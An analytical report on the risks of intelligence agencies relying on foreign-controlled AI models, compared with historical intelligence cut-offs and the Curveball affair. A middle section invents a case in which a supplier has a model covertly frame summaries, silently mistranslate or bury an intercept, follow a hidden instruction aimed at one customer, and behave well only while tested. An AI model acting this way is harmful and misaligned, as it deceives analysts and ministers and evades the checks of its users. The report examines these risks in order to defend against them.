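# Risks of relying on externally controlled AI for national intelligence analysis

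## What intelligence analysts do and where a supplier's AI can affect them

Intelligence analysis turns secret and open information into judgements a government can act on. Agencies in several countries now use AI models for parts of this work, especially language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then translate, summarise and write. Most governments can get the best of these models only from companies abroad, so they depend on *externally controlled AI*, meaning models whose training, updates or availability a foreign company or government controls. The supplier is the company that develops or serves the model, and the supplier state is the government with legal power over that company. Either could change what the user's analysts read and, as a result, what ministers believe.

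### From collection to assessment

Martin's *AI and expertise* describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe what they cannot and to interpret what it finds. A minister cannot attend another cabinet's meetings, so the service recruits someone who does. It also photographs missile sites from orbit and intercepts messages. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) divides the usual intelligence cycle into six steps. A decision-maker sets priorities, the service collects information, staff extract and label it, analysts work out what it means, the service distributes the result, and the decision-maker's response resets the priorities.

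Collection produces raw reporting, such as an intercept, an interview record or an image, which no analyst has yet judged. It can be accurate and still mislead. Jones (2026), in his *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, recalled that KGB officers in London in the early 1980s had to count the lights left on late at the Ministry of Defence, on the theory that more lights meant a strike on the Soviet Union was more likely. Even an accurate count could have misled anyone who relied on that theory.

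In Butler (2004), *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD*, Lord Butler, who led the British inquiry into pre-war intelligence on Iraq, separates three tasks: validation, analysis and assessment. Validation means checking the source by asking whether everyone along the chain quoted the informant correctly, whether he had access to what he claims to know, whether he wants money, and whether an opponent controls him. Analysis then involves examining the content and assembling single reports into strands. Assessment means choosing among them, and Butler saw a constant danger that analysts would pick the reports that reinforced what they had already concluded.

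The written product, also called an assessment, is an analyst's judgement of what the reporting means and how likely it is to be true. PHIA, the office that sets standards for British analysts (over 1,700 people, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation), wants them to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which bind the American agencies, require this too, along with weighing plausible alternatives. Both countries also define what words of likelihood mean. The British ranges below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

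| British term | Approximate range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
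| Almost certain | 95 to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how well supported an estimate is. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on their information, the rigour of their method and how fast the situation is changing. They can judge an attack "highly likely" from the word of one untested informant, but their confidence in that judgement would be low. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse the two. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 American estimate on Iraq's weapons among those that used confidence language without explaining it.

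### Dependence on collection, on judgements and on tools

A state that depends on another's *collection* receives raw reporting and assesses it itself, but cannot easily validate it. The Butler Review found that Britain's foreign intelligence service, SIS, lacked direct access to a source on Iraqi mobile laboratories. Correct reporting from that source would have removed the main evidence for judging that Iraq held recently made biological agent.

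A state that relies on another state's *judgements* is even more dependent. The supplying state discards doubtful reports before it shares the finished assessment, and the receiving state may never learn what those reports were.

Dependence on *tools* is only slightly milder than the other two kinds when the tool is a language model, even though the state keeps its own sources and analysts. A model that translates an intercept produces the version the analyst will read. One that summarises forty reports chooses among them, and one that drafts the key judgement does part of the assessment. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, argues that earlier technology changed the inputs to analysis but left the reasoning to people, whereas generative AI takes part in the reasoning. A government can therefore acquire all three dependences in one software contract. The Strategist's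 *Australia’s intelligence community can’t meet the AI age with an analogue product* urges Australia to think about AI in intelligence in "consciously sovereign terms" while learning from its allies.

### What agencies use AI for

As recently as 2024, many managers banned generative AI or limited it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents, according to *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Its use has since grown quickly, at least in the United States. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that over the next few years he plans to build AI assistants into analysts' software to flag trends,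 triage material, edit, and "help draft key judgments". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds that the 300 projects included translation and data processing. A CIA platform named OSIRIS already summarises open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*.

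The National Security Agency, which collects American signals intelligence, wants similar help. Its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The agency's Australian counterpart, the Australian Signals Directorate, used some AI tools to compile its annual report on cyber threats (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Australia Warns of 'Unprecedented' AI Threat*). The public evidence for Britain is weaker. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) says British agencies likely use AI to summarise, translate and find key information, but infers this partly from what other countries do.

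The appeal of AI triage is clear in imagery analysis. Blanchard and Taddeo describe a University of Missouri system that searched about 35,000 square miles of southeastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. It matched human analysts' 90% accuracy and worked eighty times faster. Less is publicly known about AI forecasting. They cite a report that the Chinese government built a platform to simulate geopolitical events and advise its diplomats, and they found that most commentators doubted AI could predict individual events such as a terrorist attack. They were writing in early 2023, and models have improved a great deal since.

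Agencies say much less about whose models they run. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, came into public view through a dispute in which it refused to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its tools. Ellis did not single out Anthropic, but said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it and wanted several vendors. Foreign buyers have the same worry, but unlike the CIA, they do not share a government with their American suppliers and have no legal power over them.

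### Where a supplier can change the output

A supplier shapes a model's answers at seven points. Some of these points disappear if the buyer has the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download.

| Point of control | What the supplier decides | If the buyer runs the weights itself |
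|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts and images the model learns from | Remains |
| Later training | Which kinds of answer training rewards: tone, caution, treatment of disputed subjects | Remains, though the buyer can retrain |
| Refusal rules | Which requests the model declines, through training or through separate filters | Trained refusals remain; the supplier's filters go |
| Hidden instructions | Text placed ahead of every question, which the user does not see | Goes |
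| Search sources | Which documents the model can look up, and in what order | Goes |
| Updates | When a new version replaces the old one, perhaps under the same name | The buyer chooses, but may fall behind |
| Availability | Who may use the model, how much, and until when | Goes for the copy in hand |

Robert Dover of the University of Hull, writing for Centrum Balticum, illustrates the first row. He imagines training a model on Finnish literature, idioms and schooling until it responds as a Finn might. He thinks it could help analysts test how Finns would react to a story, but could also easily produce a stereotype, because somebody has to decide which texts are essential. Every supplier makes similar choices about training texts, usually without any particular country in mind.

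The rows also differ in how precisely a supplier can target its influence. Training data affect everyone who uses the model and take months to change, whereas a hidden instruction can apply to one customer for one afternoon. A hidden instruction is therefore much better suited to making a particular judgement come out wrong.

### Four risks in one invented case

Suppose a small state watches its neighbour move two armoured brigades up to the border, and its analysts must judge whether an attack is coming. Intelligence services ordinarily face such questions; the UK government notes that British Defence Intelligence published President Putin's invasion plan the week before Russian forces entered Ukraine. The small state's analysts have satellite images of the brigades, the neighbour's announcement of a ten-day exercise, an intercept in which a medical officer asks for blood to be sent forward,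 and a conscript's call home promising to be back for the harvest. Without AI, they would write that an attack is likely, with moderate confidence. But they work with an AI model from a third country, whose government is negotiating a gas contract with the neighbour and would prefer that nobody mobilise.

*Framing* means steering a conclusion through the choice of emphasis, wording, order or context, and it doesn't require any false statements. The model's summary opens with the announced exercise and the fact that the neighbour held one last spring. It then quotes the conscript, and mentions only in the last line that medical supplies have also moved. Every sentence is true, but the analyst who reads the summary writes "realistic possibility" where she would otherwise have written "likely". On the British scale, this means the minister is told the odds are below even rather than above.

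People can mislead one another by omission without AI. Butler found that the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq did not mention that certain aluminium tubes would have needed substantial re-engineering before they could be used in a gas centrifuge, and that this omission strengthened the impression of a nuclear programme. Pfaff argues that AI influences an analyst before she reaches a decision, by affecting how she sets up the problem and which options she considers, and that an analyst short of time may accept the model's text uncritically. If she asks for hypotheses and the model offers only an exercise, a bluff and a gesture for domestic voters, she may test all three carefully and never test for an attack. The usual reassurance that a human still decides, as in Ellis's statement that the CIA's assistants "won't do the thinking", does not address this earlier influence.

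*Selective refusal* is declining, or doing worse work on, some subjects or users and not others. An open refusal delays the analysts. For example, if the model declines to estimate where the brigades would cross, citing a rule against military planning, the analysts have to work it out themselves from maps. Silent refusal is worse because the analysts see no sign of it. The model might translate the neighbour's press releases accurately but the medical officer's intercept loosely, so that "blood" becomes "stores", or rank the intercept so low in the queue that nobody opens it that week.

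*Covert influence* is the deliberate shaping of a user's judgements in the interest of a party the user does not know about. It is defined by who is acting and why, and its likely methods are framing and silent refusal. In the invented case, the supplier state orders the company to give the AI a hidden instruction, for this customer only, to prefer explanations short of war when answering questions about the neighbour. The summary might read exactly as it did before, but someone would now intend it to read that way.

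*Cut-off* is the withdrawal of intelligence, or of a model, by the party that supplies it. For example, a supplier state might suspend the export licence for an agency's model on the day a neighbouring country calls up its reservists. No analyst would be misled, but if the agency had already let its linguists go, intercepts would pile up untranslated and the assessment would reach the minister after the decision it was meant to inform. The threat of cut-off may be enough to influence a government, because a government that expects to lose its model if it annoys the supplier state has a reason to avoid doing so.

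### Deliberate acts and unintended bias

The summary that put the exercise first could have an innocent explanation. The model's training texts probably describe many military exercises that ended quietly and few that ended in invasion. Later training may have rewarded calm wording for reasons unrelated to intelligence work. The neighbour may publish more than its critics do. The fault may also lie with a source. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer, warns in the agency's journal Studies in Intelligence that informants can now use language models to invent plausible reports by feeding the models real names, office structures and their own past reporting. Even a model that nobody had tampered with would repeat the fabrication in its summary.

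An analyst who suspects a human source can work through Butler's questions about access, money and control, but when the source is a model, the supplier holds most of the evidence needed to answer them. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that agencies must understand a model's training data, biases and failure modes, but concedes that companies want to protect this information as proprietary.

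A single outcome cannot show that anyone changed the estimate either, let alone on purpose. For example, a slanted summary might lower the estimated chance of an attack from the correct 60% to 45%. If no attack comes, the lower figure looks better, but there was a 40% chance of no attack even under the correct estimate. If the attack does come, the 45% estimate had not ruled it out.

The supplier's motive makes no difference to a minister deciding whether to mobilise, but it matters a good deal for the remedy. Unintended bias tends to be steady, so a buyer that tests the model with enough questions can hope to measure it and allow for it. A supplier that biases its model deliberately can make it behave well in tests and introduce the slant only in a critical week. Dover wants analysts to state their confidence in the model as well as in the underlying intelligence, and to keep a log of each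 step that others can check. The British study *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* found that decision-makers were readier to trust AI-enriched findings when sources that did not depend on AI corroborated them. Such corroboration is sound practice as long as the second source is independent of the model. In the invented case, the satellite images would qualify if an analyst had looked at them herself, but not if she had relied on the same model's captions.

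## Shared signals intelligence and what happened when it was cut off

States relied on foreign suppliers for intelligence long before AI, above all for signals intelligence, the interception of radio, telephone and other electronic traffic. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand pool much of theirs through the Five Eyes, an arrangement that grew out of wartime codebreaking. Britain and the United States set out their part in the UKUSA agreement of March 1946, which was still the foundation of their cooperation when it was declassified, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019) states that the other three countries had become recognised collaborators by July 1948.

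*The Phantom Eye* (Battersby and Ball, 2023), a study of New Zealand's role in the Five Eyes, describes the group as an arrangement between agencies rather than an alliance between nations. The agencies have often kept cooperating even while their governments quarrelled.

### Who decides what a partner receives

The most detailed public terms for sharing signals intelligence between Britain and the United States are about seventy years old. They are in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a file that includes a revision the two countries' agencies settled informally in October 1956. The two countries agreed to exchange the results of every stage of the work: intercepted messages, studies of who was signalling to whom, broken codes and translations. Each was to send the other all its raw traffic "continuously, currently, and without request".

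Either side could exclude a piece of work from the exchange only with the other's agreement. It could also withhold a method or technique, but it had to give notice and describe what it was withholding well enough to convey its significance. Britain was therefore supposed to know roughly which American techniques it was not being given.

The file shows a looser arrangement than the one in popular accounts, where the five members divide the world between them. Under its appendix on codebreaking, one-sided responsibility for major tasks is not a main principle, and the two agencies exchange proposals to avoid duplicating each other's work. Regional specialities developed, but Battersby and Ball found that writers disagree about New Zealand's. Some give it the south-west Pacific, and others add South-East Asia or even targets near China and North Korea.

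Australia and New Zealand had weaker terms than Britain, as they were not parties to the agreement but were not treated as outsiders either. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, or of the American NSA decided which technical material was relevant to their work, and the agency that had produced it could attach restrictions. Neither Britain nor the United States could pass on the other's intercepts without consent. The NSA exchanged material directly with a centre in Melbourne that Britain, Australia and New Zealand staffed together, but in special circumstances each could withhold material from the other "at its discretion", and the clause did not require it to say so. New Zealand was further removed because its communications with the American agencies went through Australia, as Filer notes.

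### What a small partner gets, and what it gives

New Zealand receives far more signals intelligence than it could collect alone. In the mid-1980s its signals agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), worked mostly on raw traffic from GCHQ and the NSA, according to a press report of a leaked GCSB document, quoted by Schneier (2006) in *New Zealand Espionage History*. Battersby and Ball cite a 2016 official review that found New Zealand received 99 pieces of intelligence for every one it contributed. That ratio somewhat overstates the benefit, because it includes intelligence that nobody used. John Ferris, GCHQ's authorised historian, doubts how useful New Zealand's leaders found the intelligence. Still, no country of four or five million people could build a worldwide interception network, so New Zealand would not have most of this coverage without the exchange.

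The larger partners also need New Zealand. Its stations intercepted Argentine naval communications during the Falklands War of 1982, and from 1989 a station at Waihopai, in the South Island, intercepted satellite traffic for the shared network. Battersby and Ball argue that New Zealand became valuable largely because it was already a member, since its partners gave it technology it could not have obtained alone and that technology made its location useful. The South Pacific has mattered more to the United States since the Solomon Islands signed a security agreement with China. But pooled collection covers only what at least one member thinks worth watching, and New Zealand seems to have had no warning of that agreement from any Five Eyes partner.

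Five Eyes membership costs New Zealand money and may also reduce its independence. In a 2009 review, former senior official Simon Murdoch described the country's intelligence spending as partly an annual "subscription" to the Five Eyes and observed that agency heads "strive to be responsive to partner demand", the NZ Herald reported. In their 2016 review, Michael Cullen and Patsy Reddy warned of "some loss of independence", possibly including in foreign policy, but judged the arrangement a net benefit. The former Green politician Keith Locke quotes their warning approvingly in *Hard to spy gains from Five Eyes*, though he doubts their overall conclusion.

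From 2013 to 2020, New Zealand's GCSB hosted a foreign agency's system that produced intelligence capable of locating distant targets. The bureau's staff and lawyers "lost sight of the capability and its operation", according to the inspector-general's findings in The Star's *New Zealand spy agency review suggests audit of any foreign partner capabilities* (2024). The Otago Daily Times reported that the bureau had not told its minister about the system and could not see what activities it supported, including any military targeting. The inspector-general recommended a register of foreign-operated systems and an audit. A government that runs a supplier's AI on its own premises could also lose track of how the system is used, because hosting a system does not ensure that staff monitor it.

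### New Zealand after 1985

New Zealand's Labour government, elected in 1984, banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from the country's ports. The United States would neither confirm nor deny that any given ship carried nuclear weapons. On 4 February 1985 the government refused entry to a destroyer, the USS Buchanan, and within days Washington cut its "visible" intelligence and military ties with New Zealand, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*. According to an American document from that year, quoted in Newshub's *CIA documents* (2017), New Zealand had to change its policy before those ties could be restored.

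A Pentagon list of 14 February 1985, in the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* papers, covers 47 exercises, visits, talks and training places involving New Zealand and recommends cancelling most of them. New Zealand's defence attaché had already lost his place at a fortnightly briefing in Washington. The Pentagon deferred a decision on New Zealand's access to classified military intelligence, putting it on a separate list for further study until the intelligence agencies had completed a review.

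Newspapers reported cuts before the review was finished. News agency reports in another folder of the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* papers cite Jane's Defence Weekly, a trade magazine, for the claim that Washington was already denying New Zealand top-level intelligence from monitoring Soviet radio traffic in the Pacific. The library still withholds most of that folder. Time reported that New Zealand's prime minister, David Lange, told an audience in California that the cuts included "some intelligence sharing".

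How much stopped is still in dispute. Battersby and Ball set the published accounts side by side, and they contradict one another:

| Author | What happened to American intelligence |
|---|---|
| Richelson and Ball (1990) | It "virtually ceased", while New Zealand kept sending its own |
| Sheridan (2006) | New Zealand still got a range of signals intelligence, but very little American human intelligence or assessment, and almost nothing on military operations |
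| Aldrich (2010) | Washington officially withheld it, but British and Australian agencies sent their own material and even the NSA "worked gently to subvert the ban" |
| Pfluke (2019) | It kept coming, and New Zealand was the one that stopped sharing |
| Ferris (2020) | Washington and its partners mostly, but not entirely, shut New Zealand out until 2006 |
| Kerbaj (2022) | It shrank but never ended, and the NSA argued against expelling New Zealand |

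The best single piece of evidence is the 1985–86 annual report of the GCSB, which received the intelligence. The report, found in Lange's papers two decades later, recorded a drop in the flow from the United States. Yet reports from overseas rose by 33 per cent that year, and the bureau's director described its dealings with the American agencies as officially cautious but privately cordial, according to the NZ Herald. Most of the accounts are easier to reconcile if the cut was uneven. Intercepts from Britain and Australia could have kept arriving through working relationships between agencies, while American assessments and operational intelligence, which officials in Washington could block more easily, stopped. Pfluke's version fits least well, and no other author in the table supports it.

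A supplier's rules can also bind its other partners, as they did Australia. Its foreign minister, Bill Hayden, publicly defended its right to keep exchanging intelligence with New Zealand, while its prime minister, Bob Hawke, pledged not to pass on American material. These positions were compatible because the restriction depended on where the material came from. According to the journalist Greg Sheridan, Australian agencies had to house American and New Zealand liaison officers in separate sections and brief them separately, and they began marking some documents "four eyes only".

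The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, argued in *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand* that the country's military had declined because it could not replace the lost intelligence and training. But the foundation wanted the sanctions to continue, so it had a reason to present them as effective. The sanctions did not achieve their stated purpose. New Zealand kept its ban, which was still in force in 2023, and the United States restored the relationship anyway.

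The date of restoration is uncertain. Ferris puts New Zealand's return in 2006, and Battersby and Ball follow him. But RNZ (2010) reported that a leaked American diplomatic cable dates the full restoration of intelligence relations between the two countries to 29 August 2009, which would make the interruption more than 24 years long. According to the NZ Herald, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton was told in the cable to treat the matter in public as a "no comment" issue. The same set of cables shows that Washington proposed a new defence relationship in October 2007 and that by February 2008 its embassy was uneasy at how slowly New Zealand was replying. Restoration probably came in stages, and neither government announced when it was complete.

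### Ukraine in March 2025

The second cut-off was much shorter. In late February 2025 President Trump and President Zelenskyy of Ukraine argued on television in the Oval Office, and the United States then froze military aid and, from 5 March, intelligence sharing. Michigan Public (2025) reported that at talks in Jeddah on 11 March, Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a month's ceasefire and both governments said that aid and intelligence would resume. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, confirmed the next day that the pause was over, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* (2025).

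American officials were largely open about the purpose. CIA director John Ratcliffe told Fox News that Trump "had a real question" about Zelenskyy's commitment to the peace process, as quoted in WebJosh's *U.S. pauses intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025). Dawn's *US cuts off intelligence-sharing with Ukraine* (2025) more bluntly described the decision as playing hardball with an ally to force it to negotiate. Ukraine accepted the ceasefire proposal within a week. Nobody can tell how much the loss of intelligence contributed, because Washington had suspended weapons deliveries at the same time.

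Allies that held American intelligence could not automatically pass it to a country that Washington had cut off. Under the UKUSA terms of the 1950s, a partner needed the originator's consent before passing material on, and Australia was under a similar restriction after 1985. Press reports in March 2025 said that Washington had told its allies not to give American material to Kyiv, but the governments concerned published no such instruction, and it is unclear how strictly the allies followed it. They could still share intelligence they had collected themselves. The Kyiv Independent's *What Trump's intelligence sharing pause cost Ukraine* (2025) reported that France did so, although its satellites were far less capable.

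The same article describes the loss of satellite photographs from Maxar, an American company, as particularly serious. Maxar could photograph important sites at high resolution every three or four hours. Ukraine had two satellites of its own and one from Germany, and could have bought more images commercially, but at a high price. A Ukrainian intelligence soldier said the images had let his side see a Russian convoy coming and prepare for it, and that without them the troops were "somewhat 'blind'". This part of the episode is the closest to reliance on external AI, since a private company's product stopped arriving because of a quarrel between two governments.

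The pause also made it harder to aim HIMARS, American rocket launchers that Ukraine used against supply routes and ammunition depots. Crews had to find targets with their own drones. Strikes deep inside Russia suffered more, because planners need recent detail as well as a location. To attack an oil depot, for example, the head of a Ukrainian AI company said planners must know the exact position of the equipment that separates the oil and what was on the site the week before.

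Observers disagreed about how much damage the pause did. The Kyiv Independent article links it to Russian advances and to heavy air attacks, including one on Odesa on 8 March. But Russia was already advancing and bombing Ukrainian cities, and one week is too short for a good comparison. None of the article's interviewees considered the pause an irreversible catastrophe, and Ukraine kept its drones, its radio interception and its other partners. In Al Jazeera's *How will US pause on intelligence sharing affect Ukraine?*, the correspondent Alan Fisher expected a limited effect because the pause looked likely to be short. The political scientist Mikhail Alexseev expected it to have an immediate effect, whereas a halt in weapons deliveries would take about two months to matter. The two views are compatible, because losing intelligence does harm from the first day, but the total harm depends on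 how long the loss lasts.

The damage to trust may last longer. A contributor to Just Security warned that Ukrainian officials might be slower to help the United States on later, unrelated matters, and that other allies might draw the same lesson. An analysis from Carleton University recommended that NATO members, particularly the Five Eyes, close their gaps in anticipation of further shifts in American policy.

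### What a recipient can see

Ukraine knew within hours that US intelligence had stopped, but it was far less able to judge what it had been missing before then. Even in normal times, Washington shared only part of the intelligence it held, and sometimes shared it late, according to the Kyiv Independent.

In July 1985, five months after New Zealand turned the Buchanan away, French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour. No partner had warned New Zealand. The journalist Richard Kerbaj reports that New Zealand intelligence officials suggested the Americans may have detected the plot and said nothing because of the nuclear dispute. Battersby and Ball think the French service's precautions would have made the plot hard to detect, and no public evidence shows that Washington knew. But New Zealand would have had no way to tell whether a partner had known nothing or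 had chosen to keep quiet.

Counting reports does not solve the problem. In the year of the cut-off, the GCSB's overseas reports rose by a third, so an official who watched only the total would have concluded that sharing had improved. A second supplier helps more than a count, provided it collects independently. After the bombing, the GCSB asked both GCHQ and the NSA to monitor targets in France, which its own stations could not reach. If one agency had sent plenty and the other nothing, New Zealand would at least have had a reason to ask why. States that receive mainly finished judgements from allies have less to compare, as Australia and Canada found over Iraq.

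The UKUSA terms also placed British and American liaison officers in each other's agencies. These officers normally had unrestricted access to the parts that produced intelligence from communications, except where those parts held material outside the exchange. An officer working there may notice that reporting on a subject has stopped. Under an ordinary contract for an AI model, a foreign government has no such officer at the supplier.

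### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

With both shared signals intelligence and externally controlled AI, the supplier decides what is relevant, and the user sees only the result. When the NSA chose which material suited New Zealand's tasks, it did roughly what a model does when it picks four reports out of forty for a summary. A supplier state can also withdraw either service over a dispute unrelated to the service's quality, as when New Zealand lost intelligence over a port visit and Ukraine lost it over peace talks.

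A cut-off of AI could be harder to mitigate, however. New Zealand withstood its cut-off partly because people at GCHQ, in Australia and even at the NSA wanted to keep working with it, and because it had a useful location to offer in return. A customer who pays for access to a model usually has nothing similar to offer, and a supplier can disable an account without any official having to cut off a colleague. The loss would also disrupt more of the agency's work. Without American satellite images, Ukraine could still analyse everything it had collected itself, whereas an agency that had replaced its linguists with a foreign model would struggle to read even its own intercepts.

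Other differences favour the AI user. A government that has downloaded an open-weight model keeps it whatever the supplier state later decides, whereas nobody can copy a satellite constellation. Replacing a hosted model with a competitor's may also take weeks, while building a satellite programme takes years. But the replacement protects against political pressure only if it comes from a different country, and the American withdrawals and restrictions of 2026 made this limit more pressing.

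Selective omission is also easier to test for in a model than in an ally. New Zealand could not replay July 1985 without the nuclear dispute to see whether it would have received a warning. An analyst can give a model the same forty reports a thousand times, change only the name of the country, and compare what it leaves out. The comparison is of little use, though, if the supplier gives testers a less biased model than the one analysts use.

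## Curveball, the source American analysts could not question

New Zealand and Ukraine lost intelligence they had come to rely on, but before the 2003 Iraq war, the United States kept receiving reports from an ally and could not check them. The reports came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in plants mounted on trucks. American agencies relied largely on him when they judged with "high confidence", in an October 2002 intelligence estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that such plants had existed. The fullest account is in the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a panel President Bush had appointed.

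### From the interview room to Washington

Curveball flew to Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He first told immigration officials that he had embezzled Iraqi government money and faced prison at home. Then, at a refugee centre near Nuremberg, he said he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew biological agents. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, interviewed him from January 2000 to September 2001. It shared the results with the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) but would not let Americans question him, saying he hated them. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* (2005) reconstructs these events from interviews with about 30 current and former officials and other experts, including five senior Germans.

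Several people translated or summarised Curveball's statements before an analyst in Washington read them. The Germans usually questioned him in Arabic through an interpreter, though he sometimes spoke English and later some German. They sent summaries in German, instead of transcripts, to the DIA's team in Munich, which translated them into English and summarised them again. DIA headquarters then passed 95 reports to WINPAC, the CIA's centre for analysing weapons programmes, and CIA artists turned his crude sketches into detailed drawings. A CIA analyst acknowledged that translation had caused some misunderstandings, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

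Lord Butler found that Britain's SIS could not reach Curveball directly either, and at least one important detail of his account did not reach London. Curveball had described trucks that produced a liquid slurry, which was unsuitable for bombs or warheads. Butler told the Los Angeles Times that incomplete German reporting had led the British to assume the trucks could make weapons-grade agents such as anthrax spores.

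Other details seem to have been exaggerated as they were passed on. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that an eyewitness had been present when an accident at one of the plants killed 12 technicians. The BND officer who supervised the case told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had only heard rumours of an accident, but the WMD Commission recorded him as claiming to have been there. The German officials were speaking in 2005, when they had an interest in showing that he had claimed less. The transcripts might settle the matter, but *The CURVEBALL Affair* (Prados, 2007) reports that the BND refused to give them to the CIA.

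Even the American officer who had handled Curveball's reports misstated what was in them. In December 2003 he wrote to the Senate Intelligence Committee that Curveball had never claimed his project was used to produce biological agents. A month later his agency retracted the statement, and he explained that he had misread some of the reports while rushing.

Nobody at the DIA tried to establish whether Curveball was telling the truth. Its human intelligence service regarded itself as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him. But analysts could only judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible. The WMD Commission said someone also had to validate Curveball himself, as far as possible without meeting him.

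### How the estimates hardened

WINPAC's analysts found the story plausible, partly because they already suspected something similar. Iraq had hidden a large biological weapons programme before 1991, and a UN inspector had speculated in 1992 that it might be using mobile plants. Inspectors looking for such plants stopped a fleet of ice cream trucks in Baghdad but found only ice cream. CIA officials later concluded that Curveball had assembled his account from facts, Internet research and office gossip, so its agreement with existing suspicions was weak evidence for it.

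In December 2000 the American agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 WINPAC judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. A year later, the agencies judged with "high confidence" in the national estimate that Iraq "has" biological weapons. Curveball had supplied nothing new in the year before the estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters had made officials more worried about such weapons.

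In the estimate, the agencies also calculated that seven mobile plants, all working, could match Iraq's entire pre-1991 output in 14 to 26 weeks. The calculation looked more solid than it was, because Curveball had told the Germans that he had visited only one of the sites and knew of the others second-hand.

The estimate described him as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but the WMD Commission pointed out that a lay reader would take the word to mean that he was reliable. The estimate did not mention that the agencies had never had direct access to him. He also influenced judgments on subjects he had not reported on. One analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons came from confidence about its biological ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence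 Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005).

### Confirmation from the same origin

The agencies attributed their judgement about mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had provided about 100 reports, and three other people had provided one each:

- An asylum seeker described transportable plants in June 2001 and took it back in October 2003.
- A defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, described mobile research laboratories but not production plants. The DIA warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but failed to recall his report. Analysts began using it again in July, and it reached both the October estimate and Powell's speech.
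- Another informant described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The WMD Commission judged that he too had proved problematic.

Imagery analysts found buildings in satellite images that matched Curveball's descriptions of the sites and treated the match as corroboration, although they saw no mobile plants, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported. In December 2002 a CIA operations officer objected that the match showed only that he had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work. She also suspected that he had taken some of his details from public material. When WINPAC's chief analyst said she had confirmed many of the details on the Internet, the officer replied that Curveball had found them there too, a participant told the Los Angeles Times.

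Agreement from foreign services that had read the same German reports also counted as support. Several had judged Curveball credible, according to a CIA memo of December 2002. But none had independent information about Iraq's trucks. Agreement between AI models that share training data can mislead in the same way. BND officials said their American colleagues repeatedly assured them that three or four other sources had confirmed Curveball's story. The BND supervisor watched Powell's speech expecting evidence from satellites and special forces, but heard his own informant's claims.

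### Warnings that did not reach Powell

The first doubts arose in May 2000, when the BND let an American official working with the CIA meet Curveball to test his blood for signs of exposure to a biological agent. The test was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. The Germans had said that Americans could not interview him partly because he did not speak English. Early in 2001 the BND described him as "out of control" and could not find him.

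In April 2002 another foreign service, which the Los Angeles Times identifies as Britain's, told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, but that it was inclined to believe a significant part of his reporting. WINPAC's analysts knew of these concerns, but the CIA did not share the messages about his behaviour with analysts at other agencies.

Accounts conflict over what the Germans said next. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, said he had lunch with the BND's representative in Washington in the autumn of 2002 and asked for access to Curveball. By his account, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, but that the BND would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. According to Prados, CIA director George Tenet wrote in his memoir that the representative later denied using the word "fabricator" and recalled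 saying only that nobody could verify this single source.

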